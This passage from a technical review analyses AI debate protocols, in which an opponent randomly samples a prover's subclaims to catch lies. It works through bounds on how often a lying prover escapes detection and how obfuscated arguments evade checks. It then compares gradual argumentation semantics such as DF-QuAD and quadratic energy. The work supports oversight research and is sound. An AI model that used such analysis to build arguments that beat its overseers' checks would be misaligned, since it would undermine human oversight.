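3. Otherwise the opponent picks subclaim $i$ with probability $t_i / \sum_j t_j$, where the $t_i$ are the weights from the dual program. The prover then has to defend its mark on that subclaim.

At the leaf, the judge answers the question, and the prover wins if its mark agrees.

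Suppose only four of the nine studies are good, but the prover claims a majority, with $\rho = 3$. If the prover marks five studies as good, the sensitivity is 5, which is greater than $\rho$, so the prover loses at once. If it marks six, at least two of those marks are false. The opponent picks each of the six with probability 1/6, so it finds a false mark with probability at least 1/3. If the prover marks all nine, at least five marks are false, and the opponent finds one with probability at least 5/9. Marking more studies as good makes the argument less sensitive, but when the majority claim is false, it also requires more false marks.

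The weights are equal here because the six studies play the same role. Suppose instead that a claim needs one key trial to be sound and a majority of nine other studies to be good, and the prover marks six of the nine as good. The claim fails if the key trial fails or if any two of the six do. The best weights are 1 on the key trial and 1/2 on each of the six, for a total of 4. The opponent then checks the key trial with probability 1/4 and each of the six with probability 1/8, so a lie about the key trial and a pair of lies about the others each have a 1/4 chance of being caught. If the opponent picked one of the seven with equal probability, it would catch a lie about the key trial only 1/7 of the time.

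Li and colleagues cite related work by Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), whose condition amounts to giving all subclaims the same weight. In the plain majority example, that would put 1/2 on each of the nine studies. The total would be 4.5 instead of 3, because a third of the checks would go to studies the prover has already marked as bad.

### Why a lie gets caught

The proof for one level is short. Suppose the prover is defending a wrong answer to the current claim and has passed both checks. Let $B$ be the set of subclaims that it has marked wrongly. Reversing the marks in $B$ gives the true combination, for which the combining rule returns the right answer. With the prover's own marks, the rule returned the wrong one. So reversing $B$ changes the rule's answer, which makes $B$ a sensitive block, and the dual program guarantees that its weights add up to at least 1. Since all the weights together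 add up to at most $\rho$,

$$P[\text{the opponent picks a subclaim in } B]=\frac{\sum_{i\in B}t_i}{\sum_j t_j}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{\rho}.$$

If the opponent picks a subclaim in $B$, the prover is again defending a wrong answer, one level down. Unless the prover has already lost, it is still defending a wrong answer after $d$ levels with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, and the judge's answer then contradicts the prover's.

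With nine subclaims per claim, four levels and $\rho = 3$, the opponent catches a lie in at least one debate out of $3^4 = 81$. A liar minimizes its chance of being caught by marking six studies as good at each step, two of them falsely. Of the $6^4 = 1{,}296$ leaves that the opponent might then reach, $2^4 = 16$ are wrong, which is one in 81. If all nine subclaims had to be true at every step, $\rho$ would be 9, and the opponent would do no better than picking one of the full tree's $9^4 = 6{,}561$ leaves at random.

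The opponent needs 242 such debates about the same question to catch a liar with 95% probability. This is far fewer than 6,561, but it assumes the judge never makes a mistake. If the judge got 1% of leaves wrong at random, an honest prover would win all 242 debates only about 9% of the time. One would instead have to compare how often provers lose, and the difference is small, since an honest prover would lose 1% of debates and the liar about 2.2%.

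The opponent can do the sampling without knowing anything about the studies. It only has to understand how the subclaims combine, so hiding the error doesn't help the prover. In the debate about whether a large number $N$ is prime, the prover claims that none of nine intervals contains a factor. Nine claims joined by AND have a sensitivity of 9, so when $\rho = 3$ the prover loses at the second step and the opponent needn't look for a factor. The same rule rejects this argument even when $N$ is prime, so an honest prover would need a less sensitive argument for the same answer.

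### The same problems without stated probabilities

Li and colleagues show that their protocol covers the same class of problems as prover–estimator debate, namely those that the prover can split in a $\rho$-stable way into subclaims whose answers it knows. The guarantee is stronger because it holds for each question rather than on average over many. The protocol also avoids the enormous estimator. If 66 of 99 papers support a claim, the opponent only has to put a weight of 1/17 on each of those 66. A less regular rule may take more work, because the dual program for $q$ subclaims can have up to $2^q - 1$ constraints, or 511 for nine subclaims.

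The two protocols give training signals of similar strength. Under the rules of Li and colleagues, an honest prover wins every debate and a liar wins at most 80 in 81, so honesty raises the chance of winning by at least 1/81. In prover–estimator debate with the same four levels, the guaranteed reward is 1/243. Neither protocol has a method for making a fragile argument easy to check.

Li and colleagues also call honest play a dominant strategy for both debaters. For the prover, this is true whenever a stable argument exists, because honesty then always wins. For the opponent, "dominant" is a little strong, because an opponent that happened to know which study the prover was lying about would do better to pick that study than to draw one at random. Random sampling guarantees the opponent a minimum chance of success against every prover, and the opponent can work this out without studying the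 prover.

The results weaken one argument for having a debater state probabilities. The 2025 protocol avoided the problem of obfuscated arguments by letting the estimator assign a probability of 11/12 to each subclaim. The newer protocol avoids it with random checks, using weights that don't represent anyone's beliefs. The estimator's probabilities can still contain information that the random checks ignore, for instance that study 4 looks much more doubtful than the rest, but no theorem so far uses this information to give a better guarantee.

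Plain truth values also put an honest but unsure prover at a disadvantage. Suppose seven studies are good, but the prover marks only six as good and is mistaken about one of those. Its answer to the main question is right, and six marks still pass the sensitivity check. But the opponent picks the mistaken mark one time in six, and the prover then has to defend a false claim, with no way under the rules to say that it was only 80% sure.

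### A lower limit on the number of checks

No protocol can improve much on $\rho^d$ if it learns about human judgement only by asking people questions. To prove this, Li and colleagues combine the judge and an honest opponent into a single checker. The checker is given the whole tree at the start, can exchange any number of messages with the prover, and can request the human answers to $m$ questions, choosing each based on earlier answers. If every split in the tree has a sensitivity of at least $\rho$, then for any such checker there is another set of human answers that reverses the main claim but changes the checker's chance of accepting it by at most $m/\rho^d$.

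A single level with six good studies shows why. A liar can choose two of the six at random and falsely vouch for them. Any study the checker looks at then has at most a 1/3 chance of being in the false pair. With other rules, the liar can use the weights $w_B$ to choose a random block that contains each subclaim with probability at most $1/\rho$. The liar can do the same inside each false subclaim, so the probabilities multiply from level to level.

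For a checker that errs with probability at most $\varepsilon$ either way, the bound gives

$$m \ge (1-2\varepsilon)\,\rho^d.$$

A checker that always accepts a true claim and catches a false one 95% of the time needs at least $0.95 \times 81$, or 77, answers when $\rho = 3$ and $d = 4$. Repeating the debate takes 242, about three times as many. The bound applies to every individual tree, provided all its leaves contain different questions. If nine leaves contained the same question, one answer would settle them all.

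The more important assumption is that human judgement is a black box. The checker can ask for an answer but can't see how people arrive at it, and can't infer it for certain from the answers to other questions. Li and colleagues note that all earlier theoretical work on debate made the same assumption. Mathematicians have much better methods when they can see inside the computation. In the classical result that interactive proofs can handle all of PSPACE, the verifier rewrites a computation as polynomials, so that a single error shows up almost everywhere. Li and colleagues find it implausible that this would work for people, because it would require something like the source code of human judgement.

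Irving raised a related difficulty in the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post. Rewriting a problem in this way always produces plenty of independent evidence, and so a stable argument, but a prover with limited computing power may have no way of knowing whether the claims involved are true. The protocol therefore requires both stability and an honest prover who knows the answer to every subclaim.

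There may be a less drastic way past the limit. In the same discussion, Barnes hoped for a protocol that treats fragile arguments differently depending on whether the debaters would quickly see which branch contains an error if there were one. They would in a short proof about primality tests, but not in the argument about intervals. The lower bound doesn't rule out such a protocol, because this kind of knowledge doesn't come from asking people about the leaves. Li and colleagues leave open whether a protocol could use an opponent that can solve the same problems as the prover. Under the guarantees proved so far, a proof with nine necessary steps takes the same amount of work to defend whether an error in it would be obvious or impossible to find.

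## How gradual semantics compute the strength of a claim

In a debate, each split has its own combining rule, such as AND or a majority vote. Gradual argumentation instead uses a single formula to compute the strength of every argument in the graph, whatever its subject. Researchers have proposed many such formulas, and two of them can give different results for the same graph, even on whether the arguments for a claim outweigh those against it.

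### Where base scores come from

*How Many Properties Do We Need for Gradual Argumentation?* (Baroni, Rago and Toni, 2018) uses a function $\tau$ to give every argument in a QBAF its base score, but its definition does not specify where the scores come from. In the design debates of Baroni and colleagues, experts supply them. A civil engineer choosing a building's foundations scored each argument by the criterion behind it, giving 0.8 for performance, 0.2 for cost and 0.1 for construction time. For online discussions, *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation* (Potyka, 2018) suggests counting likes or retweets.

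A claim's starting score can also come from a track record. *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems* (Potyka, 2018) uses the example of experts who disagree about whether to buy a company's shares. An expert who has been right five times out of seven would start at 5/7, or 0.71. To give a short record less weight, one can add an imaginary success and an imaginary failure, which lowers the score to 6/9, or 0.67. Adding ten of each instead lowers it to 15/27, or 0.56.

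More recently, language models have supplied the scores. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to extract arguments from the text of a debate and rate them, then adjusts the ratings by the probabilities the model gave to its own output. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) starts the top claim either at a neutral 0.5 or at the score a model gives the answer when asked directly.

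Base scores in a QBAF need not be probabilities, though an expert's track record is a reasonable estimate of one. Baroni, Rago and Toni allow any ordered scale, including scales from −1 to 1 and from 1 to infinity. *On Gradual Semantics for Assumption-Based Argumentation* (Rapberger, Russo and colleagues, 2025) allows any real number and describes the base score as an argument's intrinsic plausibility. Even on a scale from 0 to 1, a claim and its negation may both have a base score of 0.8, whereas their probabilities would have to sum to 1.

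Influence also runs only in the direction of the links, from a study to the claim it supports. If we learned from another source that the drug works, we would have more reason to trust the studies that found it does. But in a QBAF, raising the base score of "the drug works" leaves the strengths of the studies unchanged. Potyka notes that this differs from probabilistic approaches, where influence usually runs both ways.

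### From the leaves to the top claim

Many gradual semantics compute an argument's strength in two steps, a decomposition that Mossakowski and Neuhaus introduced in 2018. First, the aggregation function combines the strengths of the argument's supporters and attackers into one number, which is positive if the support is stronger and negative if the attack is. The influence function then raises or lowers the argument's base score by an amount that depends on this number.

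The calculation starts at the leaves, where the pooled number is 0 and the strength equals the base score. It handles each argument after its attackers and supporters, so one pass through the graph is enough. If arguments attack or support each other in a cycle, no such order exists and the calculation has to update their strengths repeatedly.

### DF-QuAD

Rago and colleagues published the DF-QuAD rule in 2016. The letters stand for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". Write $\tau$ for a claim's base score, $s_i$ for the strengths of its supporters and $a_j$ for those of its attackers. The aggregation function is

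$$g=\Big(1-\prod_i(1-s_i)\Big)-\Big(1-\prod_j(1-a_j)\Big)=\prod_j(1-a_j)-\prod_i(1-s_i),$$

where a product over no arguments equals 1. The influence function gives the strength

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}\tau+(1-\tau)\,g & \text{if } g>0,\\ \tau+\tau\,g & \text{if } g\le 0.\end{cases}$$

The first bracket in the aggregation function is the joint strength of the supporters. Each supporter closes part of the gap that the others leave between their joint strength and 1. The second bracket is the joint strength of the attackers, calculated the same way, and $g$ is the first bracket minus the second. The influence function moves the base score a fraction $|g|$ of the way towards 1 if $g$ is positive, or towards 0 if it is negative.

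Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5, two supporters with strengths of 0.8 and 0.6, and one attacker with a strength of 0.5. The supporters' joint strength is $1-0.2\times0.4=0.92$. Subtracting the attacker's strength of 0.5 leaves 0.42, so the claim's strength is $0.5+0.5\times0.42=0.71$.

The same computation applies to larger graphs. In an example from Rago and colleagues, engineers ask how to control the ventilation in a room, and every argument has a base score of 0.5. Two arguments support a central building management system, one that it saves energy and the other that elderly occupants need simple settings. Three objections attack the second argument: user controls are fairly simple anyway, elderly people who struggle with them will probably have carers, and the building is for young professionals.

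The three objections have a joint strength of $1-0.5^3=0.875$, so the argument about elderly occupants drops from 0.5 to 0.0625. Together with the argument about energy, it gives the central system a joint support of $1-0.5\times0.9375=0.531$ and a strength of 0.766. Without the three objections, its strength would have been 0.875. The other option, letting users control the ventilation, has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength and stays at 0.5.

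### The jump in the older rule

DF-QuAD replaced the QuAD rule that Baroni and colleagues had published in 2015. QuAD applies the supporters and the attackers to the base score separately:

$$v_s=1-(1-\tau)\prod_i(1-s_i),\qquad v_a=\tau\prod_j(1-a_j).$$

Here $v_s$ is the strength the claim would have with only its supporters, and $v_a$ is the strength it would have with only its attackers. If the claim has both, its strength is the average of the two. Arguments with a strength of 0 don't count.

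QuAD has a problem when a claim with supporters gets its first attacker. In a 2016 presentation, Rago and colleagues used a version of the ventilation debate in which user control starts with a strength of 0.95, just ahead of the central system at 0.925. When someone objects that careless users can cause losses, the strength of user control drops to 0.675.

A base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.9 and an attacker at 0.2 reproduce these figures, since $v_s=0.95$, $v_a=0.4$ and the average is 0.675. Most of the drop doesn't depend on the objection's strength. An objection with a strength of 0.001 would still have cut the result to 0.725, because QuAD would have averaged 0.95 with a number close to 0.5. Similarly, if a claim has a base score of 0.5 and one attacker at full strength, adding a single negligible supporter raises its strength from 0 to 0.25.

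DF-QuAD has no such jump. With the objection at 0.2, it gives user control a strength of 0.85, and as the objection weakens to nothing, the strength returns smoothly to 0.95. Users can therefore also work backwards to find the objection strength at which the two options tie, which is 0.05. Under QuAD, no objection produces a tie, because even the weakest lowers user control from 0.95 to below 0.73. Rago and colleagues add that working backwards is undesirable where people might use it to manipulate the result.

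QuAD also changes a claim's strength when the arguments on both sides are equally strong. A claim with a base score of 0.2, one supporter at 0.5 and one attacker at 0.5 rises to 0.35. DF-QuAD leaves it at 0.2.

Baroni and colleagues knew about the jump. They argued that if nobody can find even a weak argument for a claim, the situation is peculiar enough to justify a drastic penalty. They left open whether this suits every use. Rago and colleagues consider the jump disproportionate in engineering design but possibly acceptable elsewhere, such as in online democratic debates.

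### Quadratic energy

Potyka (2018), in *Continuous Dynamical Systems for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation*, proposed a rule that adds strengths instead of multiplying. Its aggregation function, the "energy", is total support minus total attack:

$$E=\sum_i s_i-\sum_j a_j.$$

The influence function is

$$\sigma=\tau+(1-\tau)\,h(E)-\tau\,h(-E),\qquad h(x)=\frac{\max(x,0)^2}{1+\max(x,0)^2}.$$

At most one of the two $h$ terms is nonzero. The strength moves from the base score towards 1 if support outweighs attack, and towards 0 if attack outweighs support.

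For the claim with supporters at 0.8 and 0.6 and an attacker at 0.5, the energy is 0.9. Then $h(0.9)=0.81/1.81$, or about 0.448, and the strength is $0.5+0.5\times0.448$, or about 0.724, compared with 0.71 under DF-QuAD.

The results are often further apart. Quadratic energy squares the lead, so a small lead has hardly any effect. In Alfano and colleagues' example debate about a carbon tax, a claim with a base score of 0.7 has a supporter at 0.8 and an attacker at 0.6. The lead of 0.2 raises the claim only to 0.712, whereas DF-QuAD would raise it to 0.76. Under quadratic energy, a lead of 1 moves a claim halfway from its base score to 1, and a lead of 3 moves it nine tenths of the way.

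The name comes from a physical picture, in which three forces act on each strength. One pulls it back to the base score, the supporters push it towards 1 and the attackers push it towards 0. Potyka writes this as a differential equation,

$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=\tau-\sigma+(1-\tau)\,h(E)-\tau\,h(-E),$$

and takes the point where the forces balance as the final strength. Setting the left side to 0 gives the formula above. In a graph without circles, nobody needs to solve the equation, because a single pass from the leaves gives the same result.

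### The Euler-based semantics

Amgoud and Ben-Naim had already used the same sum in their Euler-based semantics, named after the constant $e$:

$$\sigma=1-\frac{1-\tau^2}{1+\tau e^{E}}.$$

For the same small example, it gives about 0.664. Amgoud and Ben-Naim arrived at their rule by listing principles a good rule should satisfy and checking existing rules against them (*Weighted Bipolar Argumentation Graphs*, 2018).

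The Euler-based rule has two drawbacks that quadratic energy avoids. First, it treats attack and support differently. With a base score of 0.5, having three more full-strength supporters than attackers raises a claim's strength by 0.43, but having three more full-strength attackers than supporters lowers it by only 0.23. Attackers can never push the strength below $\tau^2$, which is 0.25 here. Second, if a claim's base score is exactly 0 or 1, its strength never changes.

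### Six studies for, three against

Suppose "the drug works" has a base score of 0.5, six studies support it, three attack it, and all nine have a strength of 1. The energy is $6-3=3$, so quadratic energy gives $0.5+0.5\times 9/10=0.95$. DF-QuAD gives 0.5, the same as if there were no studies.

The products cause this. A supporter with a strength of 1 contributes a factor of $1-1=0$, which makes the whole product 0 and the joint support 1. Likewise, an attacker with a strength of 1 makes the joint attack 1, so when a claim has both, the difference is 0. Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, prove that one full-strength argument saturates its side in this way. Under DF-QuAD, a claim with a full-strength attacker can therefore never rise above its base score, however many supporters it has.

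In a sum, by contrast, each supporting study adds its strength to the energy regardless of the others, so six full-strength supporters outweigh three full-strength attackers by three.

Baroni and colleagues intended the saturation. They designed QuAD, the source of DF-QuAD's products, to reflect human debate, where further support adds less to a strong claim than to a weak one. They also regard 0 and 1 as special scores that an expert should give only deliberately. Scoring the nine ordinary studies below 1, as this might suggest, hardly changes the result. The table shows this for six supporters and three attackers of equal strength.

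| Strength of each study | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.599 | 0.541 | 0.552 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 | 0.632 | 0.608 |
| 0.5 | 0.555 | 0.846 | 0.769 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.940 | 0.911 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.950 | 0.932 |

Under DF-QuAD, six supporting studies against three equally strong attacking studies can raise the claim to at most 0.625, which happens when each study has a strength of about 0.21. If all the studies are stronger than that, the claim falls back toward its base score. When each has a strength of 0.9, the supporters' joint strength is 0.999999 and the attackers' is 0.999, so the claim is barely above its base score.

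DF-QuAD therefore suits debates in which one good argument settles a point and repeating it adds little. Unlike DF-QuAD, a sum suits cases where the number of studies matters, provided that the nine studies are separate pieces of evidence.

### Counterexamples and a new rule

In *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework*, Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026) collect small graphs on which they think the existing rules give wrong results. Every argument in these graphs has a base score of 1.

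- A claim has one attacker. Under the Euler-based rule, its strength stays at 1, as if the attacker didn't exist.
- Under DF-QuAD, the same claim falls to 0. Adding a second attacker and a supporter, which one might expect to cancel out, brings it all the way back to 1.
- A claim has two more attackers than supporters. Under quadratic energy, its strength is 0.2 whether the count is two against none or 102 against 100.

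The example against DF-QuAD doesn't depend on extreme scores. If every base score is 0.9, a single attacker lowers the claim's strength to 0.09, and adding the extra attacker and supporter then raises it to 0.82.

The problem with 102 against 100 affects every rule that uses only the difference between total support and total attack. Alfano and colleagues therefore divide by the amount of argument on both sides. Write $S$ for total support and $A$ for total attack. Their aggregation function is

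$$\delta=\frac{(S-A)\,|S-A|}{S+A},$$

or the same with the larger of $S$ and $A$ in the denominator. If there are no supporters or attackers, $\delta$ is 0. Two attackers against no supporters give −2, while 102 against 100 give about −0.02. Apart from its sign, this is a quantity that statisticians use to test whether a count differs from an even split.

One of their new rules puts $\delta$ into quadratic energy in place of $E$. The other has a new influence function:

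$$\sigma=\frac{1+\operatorname{clamp}(2\tau-1+\gamma\,\delta)}{2},$$

where clamp replaces anything below −1 by −1 and anything above 1 by 1. This is the "double rectified linear unit" of the title. An ordinary rectified linear unit, a common part of neural networks, cuts off its input only at the bottom. The number $\gamma$ sets how much the other arguments weigh against the base score.

With $\gamma=1$, the new influence function gives a strength of 0.5 to a claim with a base score of 1 and one full-strength attacker. If the claim instead has 102 attackers and 100 supporters, its strength stays at about 0.99. Both results fit what Alfano and colleagues expect.

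However, the clamp brings back a form of saturation. With a base score of 0.5 and full-strength studies, six for the claim and three against, $\delta$ is $9/9=1$ and the claim's strength is 1. Nine studies for and none against also give 1, so the claim is as strong when a third of the evidence contradicts it as when all of the evidence supports it. A smaller $\gamma$ would help, but would also weaken the effect of every other argument. The version based on quadratic energy avoids the problem, giving 0.75 for six against three and 0.99 for nine against none.

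Alfano and colleagues also compared the rules on 600 generated graphs, keeping the attackers' lead over the supporters near 2 while the number of supporters grew from 1 to 1,000. The distance between the claim's strength and its base score stayed the same under quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule, but shrank under the new rules. This result adds little to the counterexample, since a rule that uses only the lead must give the same result whenever the lead is the same.

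### Intuition as the standard

Researchers judge these rules mainly by whether they satisfy intuitive principles. In 2018, Baroni and colleagues gathered 29 such principles from the literature, sorted them into 11 groups and showed that two general principles, balance and monotonicity, imply all the groups. Balance requires any difference between a claim's strength and its base score to correspond to an imbalance between its supporters and attackers. Monotonicity requires that a higher base score, stronger supporters or weaker attackers never make a claim weaker.

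Both principles have strict versions. When a claim has six full-strength supporters and three full-strength attackers, these require its strength to rise above its base score. DF-QuAD fails them and satisfies only the weaker requirement that the strength not fall below the base score.

The principles leave many cases open. Under balance, the supporters count as stronger only if each attacker can be paired with a different supporter that is at least as strong. Suppose a claim with a base score of 0.5 has two supporters at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.9. Neither supporter is as strong as the attacker, and the attacker can't be paired with both supporters, so neither side counts as stronger. DF-QuAD combines the supporters into a joint support of 0.84, which is less than the attack of 0.9, and lowers the claim to 0.47. Quadratic energy adds the supporters to get 1.2, which is more than 0.9, and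 raises the claim to 0.54. If the threshold for accepting a claim is 0.5, the claim is accepted under quadratic energy but not under DF-QuAD.

Principles don't give a reason to choose between quadratic energy and its proposed replacements either, because these rules all satisfy the twelve principles that Alfano and colleagues check. DF-QuAD fails five of the twelve, and the Euler-based rule fails two. The case against quadratic energy is the example of 102 against 100, where Alfano and colleagues call the result unsatisfactory "in our opinion".

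People may reasonably disagree about how strong the claim should be, because that depends on what the arguments represent. If they are votes, 102 attackers against 100 supporters is close to a tie, and the claim should stay near its base score. But if each attacker is a separate fatal flaw in a bridge design, 100 good features don't make up for them, and a strength of 0.2 is, if anything, too high.

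None of the principles refers to whether the claim is true. The guarantees for debate compare the outcome with a correct answer, at least as the judge would see it, but a gradual semantics doesn't have to meet any such standard. Suppose six fraudulent studies support a useless drug, three sound ones attack it, and each study has a base score of 1. Quadratic energy then gives "the drug works" a strength of 0.95 without breaking any of the principles.

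The early case studies couldn't supply the missing comparison. The civil engineer who scored the foundation arguments reconstructed the debate from a past project, and QuAD favoured piles over a pad or a raft. An engineer can judge whether such a ranking seems reasonable, but nobody built the other two foundations to see whether they would have worked just as well.

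## How uncertainty moves up the tree in each approach

In the example of an obfuscated argument, a claim needed all twelve of its subclaims to be true, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability of 11/12. A gradual semantics can start from the same twelve numbers, but it usually produces a different result for the main claim because it does not represent how the subclaims depend on one another.

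### The range that twelve probabilities allow

Twelve separate probabilities $p_i$ don't determine the probability that all twelve subclaims are true. They only set limits to it:

$$\max\Big(0,\;1-\sum_i (1-p_i)\Big)\;\le\; P[\text{all true}]\;\le\;\min_i p_i .$$

The lower limit holds because the chance that at least one subclaim is false is at most the sum of each subclaim's chance of being false. Here the sum is $12\times 1/12=1$, so the limit is 0. The main claim has probability 0 if there is always exactly one false subclaim, as in the obfuscated argument.

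The main claim can't be more likely than any subclaim it needs, so the upper limit is 11/12, or 0.917. The claim reaches this limit if the subclaims are either all true or all false, for instance because all twelve rely on one laboratory test that has a 1/12 chance of being faulty.

If the subclaims are independent, the main claim has a probability of $(11/12)^{12}$, or about 0.352. Every other value in the range is possible too. Suppose the subclaims are either all true or all false with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise exactly one of them is false. Each subclaim still has a probability of 11/12, and the main claim has a probability of $11\lambda/12$.

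The dependence also determines how much anyone learns by checking a single subclaim.

| How the subclaims depend on each other | Probability of the main claim | Probability once the first subclaim proves true |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one is false | 0 | 0 |
| Independent | 0.352 | 0.384 |
| Stand or fall together | 0.917 | 1 |

The twelve marginal probabilities are the same in all of these cases, but the estimator's joint distribution over the 4,096 combinations differs in each.

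### The same case as a QBAF

In a QBAF of this case, the main claim has a base score of 1 and twelve attackers. Each attacker is the argument that one particular subclaim is false, and has a base score of 1/12. Nothing attacks or supports the attackers, so their strength is also 1/12.

DF-QuAD multiplies. With no supporters, the pooled number is

$$g=\left(\tfrac{11}{12}\right)^{12}-1\approx -0.648,$$

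and the claim's strength is $1-0.648=0.352$.

Quadratic energy adds. The energy is $E=-12\times\tfrac{1}{12}=-1$. Since $h(1)=1/(1+1)=1/2$, the strength is $1-1/2=0.5$.

Han and colleagues count a claim as true if its strength is at least 0.5. By that standard, the main claim is false under DF-QuAD and true under quadratic energy.

The subclaims have to enter as attackers because support in DF-QuAD works like OR. If the claim started at 0 and the twelve subclaims supported it with a strength of 11/12 each, its strength would be almost exactly 1, and it would stay there even if one of the twelve dropped to 0. Rapberger and colleagues remove the need to turn subclaims into attackers by letting a set of arguments attack or support a claim jointly. In their example, a forecast of bad weather and the absence of friends together count against having a picnic. Someone then has to choose how to combine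 the strengths of the arguments in a set. For the twelve subclaims, multiplying the strengths gives 0.352 again, while taking the lowest gives 0.917.

Rules for pooling attackers involve the same choice. Besides the sum and the product, Potyka lists a rule that counts only the strongest attacker and the strongest supporter. The first three rows of the table combine a pooling rule with DF-QuAD's influence function, which moves the base score in proportion to the pooled number.

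| Rule | Strength of the main claim | When the probability has the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the attackers, in proportion | 0 | Exactly one subclaim is false |
| Product, in proportion (DF-QuAD) | 0.352 | The subclaims are independent |
| Strongest attacker only, in proportion | 0.917 | The subclaims stand or fall together |
| Quadratic energy | 0.5 | Some mixture of these cases |
| Euler-based | 1 | Never |

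Potyka notes that a sum can fall outside the range in which the proportional influence function works. In this example the sum is exactly −1, the lowest value in that range.

When a claim has a base score of 1 and only attackers, choosing among the first three rules therefore means choosing an assumption about the dependence between its subclaims. The same assumption applies to every such claim in the graph, whether its subclaims share a laboratory or are unrelated.

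Quadratic energy doesn't correspond to any assumption of this kind, and its 0.5 falls within the possible range only by chance. If a claim needs only one subclaim, and that subclaim has probability 11/12, the claim's probability must be 0.917, but quadratic energy gives 0.993. If the subclaim is certainly false, the claim's probability is 0, but quadratic energy gives 0.5.

### Where DF-QuAD matches independent probabilities

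The agreement at 0.352 suggests that DF-QuAD is simply probability theory for independent arguments. This is true of some graphs.

Alfano and colleagues treat probabilistic argumentation frameworks and QBAFs as separate types that calculate an argument's degree of acceptance differently. *Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* (2014) describes one probabilistic approach, which assigns a probability to every possible subgraph. An argument's probability of acceptance is the total probability of the subgraphs in which it is accepted under the usual rules. Suppose each of the twelve attackers is present with probability 1/12, independently of the others. The main claim is accepted only if no attacker is present, which has probability 0.352.

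With attackers only, DF-QuAD's formula reduces to $\tau\prod_j(1-a_j)$. This is the probability that the claim holds on its own and that every attack fails. With supporters only, it reduces to

$$\sigma = 1-(1-\tau)\prod_i(1-s_i),$$

which statisticians call a noisy-OR: the probability that at least one of several independent causes produces an effect. The match extends through a whole tree as long as no argument in it has both attackers and supporters, because separate branches of a tree have no arguments in common.

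Most claims in a real dispute have both. Let $S$ be the joint strength of the supporters and $A$ that of the attackers. A natural probabilistic reading is that the claim is true if only the support succeeds, false if only the attack succeeds, and otherwise as likely as its base score. Under independence, its probability is then

$$P = S(1-A)+\tau\,\big[SA+(1-S)(1-A)\big].$$

This probability exceeds the DF-QuAD strength by $(1-2\tau)\cdot\min\{S(1-A),\,A(1-S)\}$. The difference is zero if one side is empty or if the base score is 0.5, the neutral starting score that Han and colleagues use for the top claim. If a claim has a base score of 0.9 and each side has a joint strength of 0.5, DF-QuAD gives it a strength of 0.9, while its probability is 0.7.

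No other combining rule removes this difference. When subclaims are independent, the probability of a given answer under any rule is a polynomial in the subclaims' probabilities, so it changes smoothly. But DF-QuAD has a kink where support equals attack, because its slope switches there from $\tau$ to $1-\tau$, unless the base score $\tau$ is 0.5.

The match also fails when an argument reaches the top by several routes, even if no argument has both kinds of link. In the earlier example, twelve subclaims rely on one laboratory test. Somebody could add the faulty test to the graph with a base score of 1/12 and have it support each of the twelve attackers, which now start at 0. DF-QuAD then gives each attacker a strength of 1/12 and the main claim 0.352, as before. The right probability is 0.917. To get it, the person building the graph has to delete the twelve attackers and let the faulty test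 attack the main claim directly.

A QBAF can express dependence, but only if someone knows about it and rearranges the graph to reflect it. The obfuscated argument similarly needs to be rewritten with a single attacker, "one of the twelve subclaims is false", that has a strength of 1. DF-QuAD then gives the correct strength of 0, but quadratic energy still gives 0.5.

*Probabilistic Argumentation with Epistemic Extensions and Incomplete Information* calls the independence assumption inappropriate in general. This objection applies to DF-QuAD whenever people read its strengths as probabilities.

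### What would make a number wrong

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (2025) allows an argument's initial strength to stand for either credence or importance. The civil engineer who scored arguments by criteria such as cost and performance was rating importance. Multiplying such scores doesn't give a probability, even where the formula looks the same as one used for probabilities.

Hunter, Polberg and Thimm (2018) explain in *Epistemic Graphs for Representing and Reasoning with Positive and Negative Influences* that an argument's final strength gets its meaning from comparison with other arguments in the same graph. The highest strength in a dense graph may equal the lowest in a sparse one, so a strength of 0.5 can be good in one graph and poor in the other, while a degree of belief of 0.5 means the same in both.

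In debate, a judge decides the outcome of a bet against a probability of 11/12. In gradual argumentation, a strength only has to satisfy the principles, which permit both 0.352 and 0.5 for the twelve attackers.

Some of the principles also conflict with reasonable belief. According to *Set Contribution Functions for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation and their Principles* (2025), DF-QuAD, quadratic energy and the Euler-based rule all satisfy bi-variate independence. This principle requires an argument's strength to stay the same when someone adds an unconnected graph, and is unrelated to probabilistic independence. Bi-variate directionality further requires influence to travel only along the links.

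Suppose two studies come from the same laboratory and no link connects them. If one proves fraudulent, most people would trust the other less, but under these principles the second study's strength can't change. Hunter and colleagues therefore reject both principles as general requirements for belief, though they present this as a difference of purpose, not a fault in gradual semantics.

They also discuss an experiment that used two stories with the same formal structure. In the first, a reliable weather service contradicts a less reliable one, and a newspaper then reports that the reliable service has cut its resources. In the second, a recommended mechanic contradicts a car dealer, and a friend then reports that the mechanic made unnecessary repairs. People judged the two stories differently, but a gradual semantics gives both the same strengths if the base scores are the same. A defender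 can answer that the base scores should differ, and Hunter and colleagues grant that such scores provide some flexibility, but the scores then have to be chosen to compensate for whatever the formula gets wrong.

Their own proposal, the epistemic graph, uses a probability distribution over sets of arguments, much like the estimator's joint distribution. The modeller writes constraints on it, such as "if A is believed, B is not". Several distributions may satisfy the constraints, so the result can be a range, whereas a gradual semantics always returns one value. For someone who knows only the twelve marginal probabilities, the accurate answer is a range from 0 to 0.917. Morveli-Espinoza, Nieves and Tacla also drop the single precise number in *A Gradual Semantics with Imprecise Probabilities for Support Argumentation Frameworks*, which covers graphs that contain only support.

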